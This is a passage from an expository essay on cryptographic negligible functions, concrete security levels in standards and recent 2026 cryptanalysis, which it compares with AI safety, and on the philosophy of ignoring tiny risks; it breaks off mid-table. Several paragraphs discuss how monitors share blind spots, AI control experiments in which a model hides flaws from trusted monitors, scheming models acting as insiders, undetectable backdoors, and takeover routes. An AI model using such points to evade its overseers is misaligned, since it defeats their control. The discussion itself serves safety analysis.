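Cryptographers chose this definition because an attacker can try more than once. If an efficient attack takes n^3 steps, running it n^2 times takes n^5 steps, which still counts as efficient. A useful definition must therefore ensure that a negligible chance of success stays negligible over any polynomial number of attempts, as this one does.

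Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at most f(n), where f is negligible, and the attacker makes p(n) attempts, where p is a polynomial. The chance of at least one success is no more than p(n)f(n). For large n, p(n) is below some power n^d. Because f is negligible, f(n) is eventually below 1/n^(c+d), whatever c the skeptic names. So

p(n)f(n) < n^d × 1/n^(c+d) = 1/n^c,

and the total is negligible too. The attempts don't have to be independent, since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

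The same reasoning fails for n^−100, because an attacker who makes n^100 independent attempts, a polynomial number, has about a 63% chance of success. It also fails for 2^−n if the attacker makes 2^n attempts, roughly the number needed to try every key, but the definition excludes such an attacker as inefficient.

### Adding up small steps

Security proofs use this property to split one large change into many small ones. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts a message bit by bit. To show that an attacker cannot tell an encryption of 000 from an encryption of 111, put 100 and 110 between them, so that neighbors differ in only one bit. Let P(m) be the probability that the attacker's program outputs 1 when given an encryption of m. Then

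P(000) − P(111) = [P(000) − P(100)] + [P(100) − P(110)] + [P(110) − P(111)],

because the middle terms cancel. If changing one bit never alters the output probability by more than ε(n), the whole difference is at most 3ε(n). For a message of L bits it is at most L × ε(n). As long as L is polynomial in n and ε is negligible, the total is negligible. Cryptographers call the messages in between hybrids, and the method a hybrid argument.

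Goldwasser and Micali used an early form of the hybrid argument. Suppose an attacker could distinguish two 1,000-bit messages with an advantage of 1%. Changing one message into the other one bit at a time takes at most 1,000 steps, so the attacker must be able to distinguish the messages before and after at least one step with an advantage of at least 1 in 100,000. Goldwasser and Micali showed how to find such a pair and use it to make progress on the number theory problem they had assumed was infeasible.

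The argument works only if the chain has at most polynomially many links, as Rosulek notes. A single negligible bound must also hold for every link. Suppose the advantage at link i is 1 when n = i and 0 otherwise. Each link's advantage is then negligible, because it is zero for all n > i, but at every n the advantages of the first n links add up to 1.

Irpan (2016) notes that researchers use the same method in imitation learning, where an AI learns to act by copying an expert. The hybrids are runs in which the AI takes the first i steps and the expert takes the rest. Handing one more step to the AI worsens the outcome only slightly if the expert can recover from whatever the AI does. The proof therefore assumes that no single wrong move can be fatal, an assumption Yampolskiy would not accept for an advanced AI.

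### Why no single number is negligible

A negligible function can be large at any particular n, and a function that is not negligible can be tiny.

| Function | Negligible? | n = 128 | n = 1,024 | n = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−n | Yes | 2^−128 | 2^−1,024 | 2^−65,536 |
| n^(−log n) | Yes | 2^−49 | 2^−100 | 2^−256 |
| 2^(−√n) | Yes | 2^−11.3 | 2^−32 | 2^−256 |
| n^−100 | No | 2^−700 | 2^−1,000 | 2^−1,600 |

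At n = 128, n^−100 is by far the smallest of these functions, although it is the only one that fails the definition. The function 2^(−√n) meets the definition but is about 1 in 2,500 at that size. The function n^(−log n) doesn't drop below n^−100 until n passes 2^100, and no computer could store a key that long.

A function that equals 1 up to n = 1,000 and 2^−n after that is also negligible, since the designer can answer every challenge with an N of at least 1,000. If this function gave an attacker's chance of breaking a cipher with an n-bit key, the attacker would always break the cipher at 128 bits. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives a milder example, in which an attacker who works for n^3 minutes succeeds with probability 2^40 × 2^−n. At n = 40, the attack takes about six weeks and always works. At n = 50, it takes about three months and works about once in a thousand times.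 At n = 500, it takes more than two centuries and succeeds with probability 2^−460.

A nonzero constant is never a negligible function. Even a failure probability fixed at 10^−1,000 does not qualify, because 1/n drops below it once n is large enough. So in the cryptographic sense, it is meaningless to ask whether a risk of 1% per month or 1 in a billion is negligible without first specifying which parameter the designer can raise and how the risk changes as it increases.

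Boneh and Shoup (2017) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that their formal definitions capture the intuitive meaning of "efficient" and "negligible" "only very crudely". Anyone who deploys a cipher still has to choose a value of n and work out how secure the cipher is at that value.

### Looking for a security parameter in AI

The theory is useful in practice because raising n adds a little work for the defender and a lot for the attacker. In one of Katz and Lindell's invented examples, the honest users run for 10^6 × n^2 computer cycles, while an attacker who runs for 10^8 × n^4 cycles succeeds with probability at most 2^(−n/2). With 2 GHz computers and n = 80, the users wait 3.2 seconds, and three weeks of attack has at most a 2^−40 chance of success. Faster computers can make this cipher safer. If everyone upgrades to 8 GHz, the users can double n and still wait only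 3.2 seconds, while the attacker needs more than 13 weeks for at most a 2^−80 chance.

An AI counterpart to the security parameter would be a quantity, n, that a developer could raise at modest cost to reduce the rate of catastrophic failure faster than the system's use grew. If the chance of failure per use were a negligible function of n, any polynomial growth in use would be safe in the long run. A weaker relationship could be enough if use grew slowly. For example, if use grew as n^2 and the failure rate fell as n^−3, the expected number of failures would still shrink.

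When a developer encrypts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, the length of the key is a real security parameter. But a longer key only makes the weights harder to steal and doesn't change what the model does when the developer runs it. The obvious candidates for parameters that might govern its behavior are the scale of the model, the number of monitors and the amount of testing. Nobody has shown that increasing any of them makes the probability of catastrophic failure fall off in this way.

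Larger models trained with more computing power make fewer errors on many tasks. In scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of training runs, multiplying computing power by k typically multiplies the reducible part of the prediction error by about k^−α, where α is less than 1. Because this error falls only as a power of k, it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If α were 1/2, a thousandfold reduction would take a million times as much computing power. If use also grew in proportion to computing power, a hundredfold increase would cut the errors per use by a factor of 10 but multiply the total number of errors by 10. Better algorithms can reduce errors faster, but a developer cannot produce them at will, as a cryptographer can lengthen a key.

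Prediction error is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. If the model is scheming, a developer who makes it more capable also strengthens the attacker, whereas lengthening a cryptographic key does not strengthen a codebreaker.

**Monitors.** Redundancy looks far more promising in theory. If each monitor misses a dangerous action 10% of the time and they fail independently, k monitors all miss it with probability 10^−k, which is negligible in k, while the work of running them grows only in proportion to k. A similar result holds for algorithms that use random numbers. If an algorithm is wrong 1% of the time on every input, running it three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 0.03%. Taking the majority of three such majorities, which requires nine runs, reduces it to about 3 in 10 million.

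This works because each run uses fresh random numbers and because no input is especially hard. AI models do have especially hard inputs. If a model gives the wrong answer to some question 90% of the time, a majority vote of three independent runs is wrong 97% of the time. Monitors can also share a blind spot, like the three safety checks in the earlier example. If every monitor misses the same one dangerous action in a thousand, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that all k of them miss an action is

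0.001 + 0.999 × 10^−k.

Three monitors miss about 0.2% of dangerous actions, six miss about 0.1%, and a million would still miss 0.1%. Because of this constant term, the miss rate is not a negligible function of the number of monitors.

The size of that term for real safeguards is an open question. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that safety researchers increasingly rely on layers of protection because no single alignment technique guarantees safety. Each technique may well fail under some conditions, so the value of adding layers depends on how much those conditions overlap. Using different kinds of safeguard may reduce the overlap, but a developer who wanted to treat the number of layers as a security parameter would have to show that new layers keep catching what all the earlier ones missed.

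Testing measures risk but does not reduce it unless developers fix the flaws it finds. If a system passes N independent, realistic tests without a failure, the results support an upper limit of roughly 3/N on its failure rate. Doubling the number of tests only halves this limit, so if the developer then doubles the system's use, the limit on expected failures returns to its original value.

More testing also doesn't help if all the tests have the same flaw. Developers could use AI agents to do far more safety research than people could. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could lead developers to believe a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work.

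## Fixed security levels in working cryptography

Software that encrypts a web page uses a key of fixed length, usually 128 or 256 bits. Bellare (1999) observed in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that engineers need to know how many computing steps a scheme can withstand, and that the terms "polynomial" and "negligible" describe this only loosely.

Concrete security supplies the missing numbers by guaranteeing that no attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage above ε. A query is a request to the system under attack, for instance to encrypt a message the attacker has chosen. Bellare, Desai and colleagues developed this approach for ciphers with a shared secret key in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (2000), first presented in 1997.

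One of their definitions is a game in which the attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. The system encrypts either the left or the right message of every pair, making the same choice throughout, and the attacker has to say which. The advantage is the probability that the attacker answers "right" when the system encrypts the right messages, minus the probability of the same answer when it encrypts the left ones. An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who always answers correctly has an advantage of 1. The security of the cipher is measured by the largest advantage any attacker can get with the given resources.

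Bellare and colleagues limit steps and queries separately because an attacker can usually buy more computers more easily than they can get more messages out of a victim. The distinction matters in their analysis of cipher block chaining, a common method that cuts a message into blocks and mixes each block with the previous encrypted one. They proved that the attacker's advantage is at most about

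2ε′ + (s² − s)/2^l,

where ε′ is the best advantage against the underlying cipher, s is the number of blocks encrypted and l is the length of a block in bits. The older cipher DES has 64-bit blocks. After 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, the second term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which has 128-bit blocks, the same number of blocks gives 2^−64. The length of the key does not appear in the second term, so a longer key would not have helped DES here.

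### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps. For attacks that succeed only sometimes, cryptographers divide the number of steps by the probability of success.

Suppose an attacker tries 2^80 different values for a random 128-bit key. The chance that the right key is among them is

2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48,

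or about 1 in 280 trillion. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need two weeks for this. Dividing 2^80 steps by a success probability of 2^−48 gives 2^128, so the cipher still has 128 bits of security against this attack.

The security level drops if the attacker doesn't care whose key they find. If about a million users (2^20) each encrypt the same opening message under their own key in the same way, the attacker can compare each guess with all the results at once. The same 2^80 guesses then have a 2^−28 chance, about 1 in 270 million, of finding somebody's key. The group therefore has only 108 bits of security, even though each user has a 128-bit key.

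### Numeric limits in standards

The failure probabilities accepted in cryptography standards range from 1 in 100,000 to less than 1 in 10^50. Some concern attacks and others concern accidents that an attacker could exploit.

| Event | Accepted probability | Where | Why that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number meant for one use repeats under the same key | 2^−32 over the life of the key | NIST SP 800-38D | More computing power doesn't make a repeat likelier, and the damage is limited to one key |
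| An attacker breaks the encryption of a connection | About 2^−57 after 2^24.5 full-size records | TLS 1.3 (RFC 8446), with AES-GCM | Replacing the key costs almost nothing |
| Two honest parties fail to agree on a key | 2^−138.8, 2^−164.8 or 2^−174.8, depending on the version | ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Failures can leak the secret key, and attackers can search offline for messages likely to cause them |
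| A participant in a joint computation cheats unnoticed | 2^−40 | Common practice among researchers | A cheater gets one try per run, and a lower level costs more work |
| A random guess at a password succeeds | 1 in 1,000,000 per try and 1 in 100,000 per minute | FIPS 140-2 | The attacker has to try each guess on the device itself |

The first row concerns Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a widely used method for encrypting messages with AES and detecting changes to them. Every message needs a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once with a given key. NIST, the US standards agency, requires that the probability of a repeat be no greater than 2^−32, and calls this requirement "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". A single repeat is serious because GCM masks each message's authentication tag with a value that depends on the nonce. If two messages share a nonce, an attacker can combine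 their tags to cancel the mask. As Packt's *16.2 GCM security* explains, the attacker can then compute the authentication key and forge messages.

Senders often choose 96-bit nonces at random. Among m nonces there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−96. For 2^32 messages there are about 2^63 pairs, so the chance of a repeat is about

2^63 × 2^−96 = 2^−33,

which is half of what NIST allows. This is why NIST caps the use of a key at 2^32 messages when the nonces are random. With 2^40 messages, 256 times as many, the chance would rise by a factor of about 65,000 to 1 in 131,000. The cap doesn't apply to senders who build 96-bit nonces from a device number and a counter, since a counter that works properly never repeats.

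NIST's limit applies to each key, but a large service has many keys. If it used each of a million keys up to the limit, the chance of a repeated nonce under at least one of them would be about 2^−13, or 1 in 8,000. For an operator who cares about the whole service, 2^−32 per key may be too lenient. The telecommunications company Ericsson (2025) asked NIST for stricter limits on nonce collisions when the agency was revising the standard.

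In TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, software can lower the risk of a successful attack by changing keys, which takes a fraction of a second. Its designers so advise changing keys before sending about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes. The attacker's advantage grows with about the square of the amount of data, so a long connection under a single key would gradually lose its security margin.

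A much larger probability can be safe if attackers cannot test guesses on their own computers. FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic devices, allowed a random guess a one-in-a-million chance of success. A thief who copied the stored password data and tested a million guesses a second could find a secret that weak in about a second. A device that checks each guess itself can limit the rate of guesses. Even so, an attacker guessing continuously at the maximum permitted rate would have a 1.4% chance of getting in within a day and a 63% chance within 69 days, so the limit is adequate only if somebody notices the attempts and stops them.

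ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key over a public network, is designed to fail far less often than once in 2^40 exchanges, because an attacker who causes failures can learn about the secret key from them. If a failure only meant that the two sides had to try again, a rate of 2^−40 would be more than low enough. Even 2^80 ordinary exchanges with the smallest version would produce a failure with a probability of only about 2^−59.

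The 2^−40 level comes from protocols in which people who don't trust one another compute something together, such as the winner of a sealed auction. In some of these protocols, one participant prepares many scrambled copies of the computation, and the others open and check a random selection. Each extra copy can halve the chance of successful cheating, so a level of 2^−40 takes about 40 copies and 2^−128 would take more than three times as many. Faster computers don't improve the cheater's odds, and a failed attempt exposes the cheater. By comparison, lengthening an AES key from 128 to 256 bits requires only about 40% more work per block and multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^128.

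### What the bounds depend on

A cryptographic proof usually shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as breaking something simpler. In Bellare's description, the proof shows how to use any program that breaks the scheme to build a second program that breaks the underlying cipher or solves the underlying mathematical problem. Anyone who believes the second program cannot exist must conclude that the first cannot either.

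The conclusion holds only if the hardness assumption is true, the attack model includes what real attackers do, the proof contains no mistake and the software does what the proof describes. Bellare points out that attackers can learn a key by timing a computer's calculations or measuring its power use, neither of which appears in the usual models, and that programmers make mistakes, administrators lose passwords and insiders betray their employers. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of these conditions fails, the total risk may be far higher than 2^−128.

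OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages, failed because its security proof was wrong. Phillip Rogaway, who co-wrote the 1997 paper on concrete security, published it in 2004 with a proof that it was secure as long as the underlying cipher was. It became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who got the system to encrypt one chosen message could forge another without breaking the underlying cipher, AES. The proof left out a condition on how the method used the cipher for the last block of a message, and experts had missed the mistake for 14 years.

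SIKE failed because its security assumption was wrong. It was a candidate for a post-quantum standard, one designed to resist quantum computers, and it assumed that certain maps between elliptic curves were hard to find. Its designers intended the smallest version to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to another round of its competition, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke that version in about an hour on a single processor core. They broke the largest version in less than a day. Longer keys gave almost no protection because the attack exploited extra information that SIKE published with each key.

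HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme, lost part of its strength in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's model had found, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model developed and verified it in about 60 hours. The estimated number of steps needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest version, from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack. According to CyberScoop, HAWK would need keys twice as long to restore its strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* in the newsletter qtonicquantum. They had known about the attack since June. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had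 passed two rounds of expert review.

An assumption can also fail without anyone learning how to attack the scheme. *On ideal lattices and learning with errors over rings* (2012) offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem that underlies several post-quantum schemes. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objects that the proof assumes problems on ideal lattices, a special kind of mathematical grid, are hard, and that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption. If the blog is right, the proof gives little reassurance, but the schemes may still be secure.

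These cases suggest that a well-reviewed scheme is much more likely to fail within a decade than a newcomer would infer from its bits of security. The bits measure how much computation the best published attack needs, without accounting for the chance that somebody will find a better one.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on a family of lattice problems that support two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and breaking a lattice scheme typically requires finding a grid point near a given location. Both standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes keys shorter and computations faster.

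The attack runs on a quantum computer and exploits that pattern. The size of the lattice depends on the degree n of each structured component and the number of components, called the rank. For a fixed rank, the attack takes n^(c log₂ n) steps, where c is a constant. Cryptographers call this quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function such as 2^n. The textbook definition of an efficient attack requires polynomial time, so it excludes this one, but the attack still alarmed cryptographers because they had expected the number of steps to grow much faster with n.

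At practical sizes, the constant c determines whether the attack is feasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have n = 256, for which n^(c log n) equals 2^(64c). The attack would take 2^64 steps if c were 1, which a sufficiently large quantum computer might manage, but 2^1,280 steps if c were 20, which is too many for any computer.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 20 and that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps.

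| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |

The new attack outperforms the old one only at sizes where both are hopeless, and the actual situation is similar. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the NIST standards than the best earlier attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Several of the cryptographers on the panel had seen the results two weeks early. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommended that people who already use the standards do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys or software could introduce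 mistakes.

The standards have some further protection because they reach higher security levels by raising the rank while n stays at 256. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that the computation the attack needs is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The practical effect may therefore depend on whether somebody can reduce this dependence on the rank.

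CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. These statements are compatible, because a scheme can be as hard to break today as it was last month and still be more likely to be broken within twenty years.

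An even more extreme example came in October, when OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a large family of logic problems takes exponential time to solve, and many proofs that other problems are hard depend on it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, applied the result to lattices and likewise found no realistic size at which it would help an attacker.

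Other recent discoveries do affect systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details, but they say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

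The companies point out that the weaknesses have always existed. The affected systems were therefore weaker than people thought, and no measurement of their past performance would have revealed it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries. It also argues that designers should now choose key sizes large enough to withstand AI-assisted attacks. Goldwasser's company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, but CIRG gives similar advice.

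### What AI safety can borrow

Cryptographers can defend very small probabilities because they have a precisely defined attack, an assumption that many experts have tried to refute, an adversary outside the system, and a way to add a safety margin with little extra computation. AI developers have some of these for narrow questions.

Differential privacy, a method of limiting what a trained model can reveal about the people in its training data, is the closest AI equivalent to a fixed security level. It requires that adding or removing one person's record multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise an attacker's odds that a given person was in the data by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The bound holds even for attackers with unlimited computing power, so it needs no hardness assumption.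 As in cryptography, the guarantee still depends on a correct proof and on software that implements the method correctly. It also covers only this kind of leak and doesn't limit other risks, such as the model helping someone build a weapon.

Researchers have also defined attack games for AI systems that might work against their developers. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a strong model write code, and used a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human checks to try to catch any flaw it hid there. They also played the attacker, looking for the strategy that would get the most flaws through. The attacker's success rate can be measured, but only for the strategies that somebody thought to try, whereas a cryptographic bound covers every attacker with the stated resources. A more capable model might find a better strategy, so the measured rate could be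 too low.

Nobody has written down a game for an AI catastrophe. A cipher's attacker wins by telling two sets of encrypted messages apart, but the AI Futures Project could not identify a single moment at which an AI takeover becomes irreversible. The possible moves are also open-ended. An AI could persuade an employee, exploit an unknown software flaw or use a scientific discovery that no human has made. A developer could define a game that includes persuasion and software exploits, but the resulting bound would not cover attacks that use such a discovery.

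AI safety also lacks a hardness assumption like those used in cryptography. Cryptographers can show that breaking certain schemes would require factoring large numbers, a problem people have worked on for centuries. Nobody has shown that an AI would have to solve a comparably well-studied problem before it could deceive its overseers. One known link between such problems and AI helps the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could plant a hidden trigger in a model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester who can only query the model could find an input that reveals the trigger.

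The usual proof about encryption assumes that the attacker knows the method but not the key, and that the sender and receiver follow the rules. These assumptions roughly fit a developer guarding against people who misuse a model or try to steal it. A scheming AI is more like an insider, which Bellare lists among the things a proof leaves out. It works for the developer on the developer's computers, and it may help write the software that monitors it. The developer can keep some secrets from it, such as which tasks are tests, but a capable model may guess them.

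Some cryptographic protocols tolerate dishonest participants, including the ones that use the 2^−40 level. They work because the participants agree beforehand on exactly what to compute, so a wrong result has a mathematical definition. Such a definition exists when an AI multiplies matrices or supplies a formal proof, but not when it advises a government or designs its own successor, because nobody can specify the correct output in advance.

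A safety margin is also much harder to add for AI. A cryptographer who doubts a 128-bit key can switch to a 256-bit key the same day. AI developers know of no comparable security parameter for a model's behavior, and if they stop well below a dangerous capability or test for another six months, they give competitors time to catch up.

HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme without much harm because nobody depended on it yet and other signature schemes were available. Engineers can replace even a widely used cipher and protect later messages, though not those somebody has already recorded. Because cryptographers can recover in these ways, they can reasonably rely on assumptions that might turn out to be false. An AI developer may not be able to recover if a safety assumption fails during an AI takeover.

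## Whether small probabilities may be treated as zero

Cryptographers ignore the chance that an attacker guesses a 128-bit key on the first try. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to ignore a possibility merely because it is improbable. Under the de minimis principle, it is rational to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, however good or bad that outcome would be.

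The standard alternative is expected utility theory, which multiplies the value ("utility") of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. An unlikely outcome gets a small weight, but never zero.

Expected utility theory and a probability threshold often lead to the same decision. Suppose a new drug factory would save 10 lives but has a 1 in 10 million chance of an explosion that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 0.001 lives, so the benefit outweighs the risk. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in a million would also approve the factory, without considering the death toll. If the explosion would instead kill a billion people, the expected loss rises to 100 lives, so someone using expected utility theory would reject the factory, but someone using the threshold would still approve it.

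Ignoring a risk also differs from accepting one. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, point out that a patient may accept a high risk of side effects for a great benefit, which doesn't make that risk de minimis. They also mention a version of the principle that sets the threshold on expected loss. That version accounts for severity, but it can't be used to dismiss a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and philosophers want a threshold mainly to dismiss tiny probabilities of enormous stakes.

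### The case for a threshold

People often ignore small risks. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith gives the risk of a fatal car accident as one he would ignore. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set his threshold for treating a probability as zero at 1 in 10,000 because this was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people don't worry about. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death of a 47-year-old man and a 37-year-old man.

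In the 20th century the mathematician Émile Borel proposed several thresholds for negligible probabilities. He considered a probability of 1 in a million negligible "on the human scale", since it was roughly a Parisian's chance of dying in traffic on a given day. For the whole Earth he used 10^−15, and for the cosmos 10^−50. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends treating small probabilities as zero in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 51 times in a row. He thinks other people may reasonably choose different ones.

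The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities to solve a puzzle he had invented, the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. The expected winnings are

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

which is infinite. Yet half of all players win only $2, and only 1 in 512 wins more than $1,000. Few people would pay even $100 to play. A player with Buffon's threshold ignores every prize that takes 14 or more flips and values the game at about $13. With Monton's threshold it is worth about $50.

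Pascal's mugging is a more recent puzzle, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed from informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks for some money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the chance that he is telling the truth is 1 in a quadrillion, the offer is worth a thousand happy days in expectation. If the victim thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that any sure benefit is worse than a chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome. Fanaticism implies that the victim should pay, but a victim who treats probabilities below some threshold as zero would refuse.

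Defenders of expected utility theory sometimes argue that following it gives better results in the long run. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, replies with a story in which Satan offers humanity 20 million bets, one every fifty years. Each loss means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and the chance of ever winning is so small that humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. But the prize is so large that, if the value of happy lives has no upper limit, expected utility theory still recommends taking every bet. The average outcome would eventually be good, but only over a far longer series of bets than anyone will live through.

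Monton thinks people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), claims only that they may do so. He argues that practical decisions, like other practical activities, don't require infinite precision, so for each decision there are some "rationally negligible probabilities".

### Splitting a risk and adding risks up

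Whether a probability is small enough to ignore can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Martin Smith gives the example of a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. A buyer who ignores probabilities below 1 in 15,000 must consider the risk of asbestos but can ignore the risk of each type, even though the house is the same. In the same way, someone could divide a 10% chance of death into a million ways to die, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and ignore them all.

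Some choices have only improbable outcomes. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery with so many possible prizes that each is very unlikely. Almost all the prizes are gains, so the lottery is clearly worth playing, but a player who ignored every unlikely prize would have nothing left to evaluate. Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as one outcome. This would combine the two types of asbestos if they were equally harmful, but not if one were slightly worse.

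Risks also add up across people. If each of 8 billion people faces a 1 in a million chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the individual risks are independent, thousands of people will almost certainly die, although each person's risk is no higher than the one Borel called negligible. In Kosonen's example, a man fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. The shot therefore seems good for each person in the crowd, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

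A threshold must therefore depend on how many people are exposed. The philosopher Martin Peterson wrote in 2002 that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10^−12 is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that in a population of 10^20, about 100 million people would die from that risk. Borel had partly anticipated the problem, since he got his figure for the Earth, 10^−15, by dividing 1 in a million by a billion, roughly the number of people then alive. If 8 billion people each face a risk of 10^−15, the chance that any of them dies is only 8 in a million.

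This adjustment doesn't help when everyone faces the same event. A 1 in a million chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people also means 8,000 expected deaths, but its probability is 1 in a million whether we consider one person or the whole population. Someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore that risk but not a 1 in 5,000 chance that one person dies. This objection is more serious than the others for human extinction, because the rule ignores severity and no way of adding up probabilities can correct that.

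Small risks add up over repeated choices, even for one person. Someone who ignores a daily 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is ignoring a 3.6% risk over a year and a 31% risk over ten years. A negligible function in cryptography stays negligible over any polynomial number of repetitions, but repeated risks that each fall below a fixed threshold can together exceed it.

When many people choose separately, they can all die even if each of them follows the rule correctly. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defense stations stops it. Suppose there are 100,000 stations, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and that firing has a small downside. If every station fires, the chance of stopping the asteroid is 99.3%. But each station's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so if every operator uses that threshold, they all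 ignore their chance of making a difference and none of them fires.

### Arbitrary cut-offs and dominated options

Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger. He also rejects two ways to draw the line that look less arbitrary. One is to ignore risks no greater than those found in nature, but radon is natural and causes cancer. The other is to ignore risks whose effects nobody could detect. Peterson answers this with a borrowed example in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, from baselines of about 0%, 1% and 10% respectively. Deaths caused by the first substance are easy to attribute to it, while those caused by the third are impossible to distinguish from random variation, even though the added risk is the same.

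Peterson concludes that the threshold is vague. Some probabilities are clearly negligible and others clearly are not, but there is no exact boundary between them, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. That is a fair answer to the question about the extra 0.001%, but it doesn't help anyone choose between Buffon's threshold and Monton's.

Ignoring an outcome can also make a worse option look as good as a better one. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a committee choosing between two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child visits is below the threshold, the principle ranks the paints as equally good, although the safer one dominates the other, meaning that it is never worse and might be better. The principle likewise gives the committee no reason to take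 a free precaution against a risk below the threshold.

An obvious remedy is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. The committee would then choose the safer paint, but Kosonen shows that the remedy doesn't always work. In her example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and a player chooses between two prospects:

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
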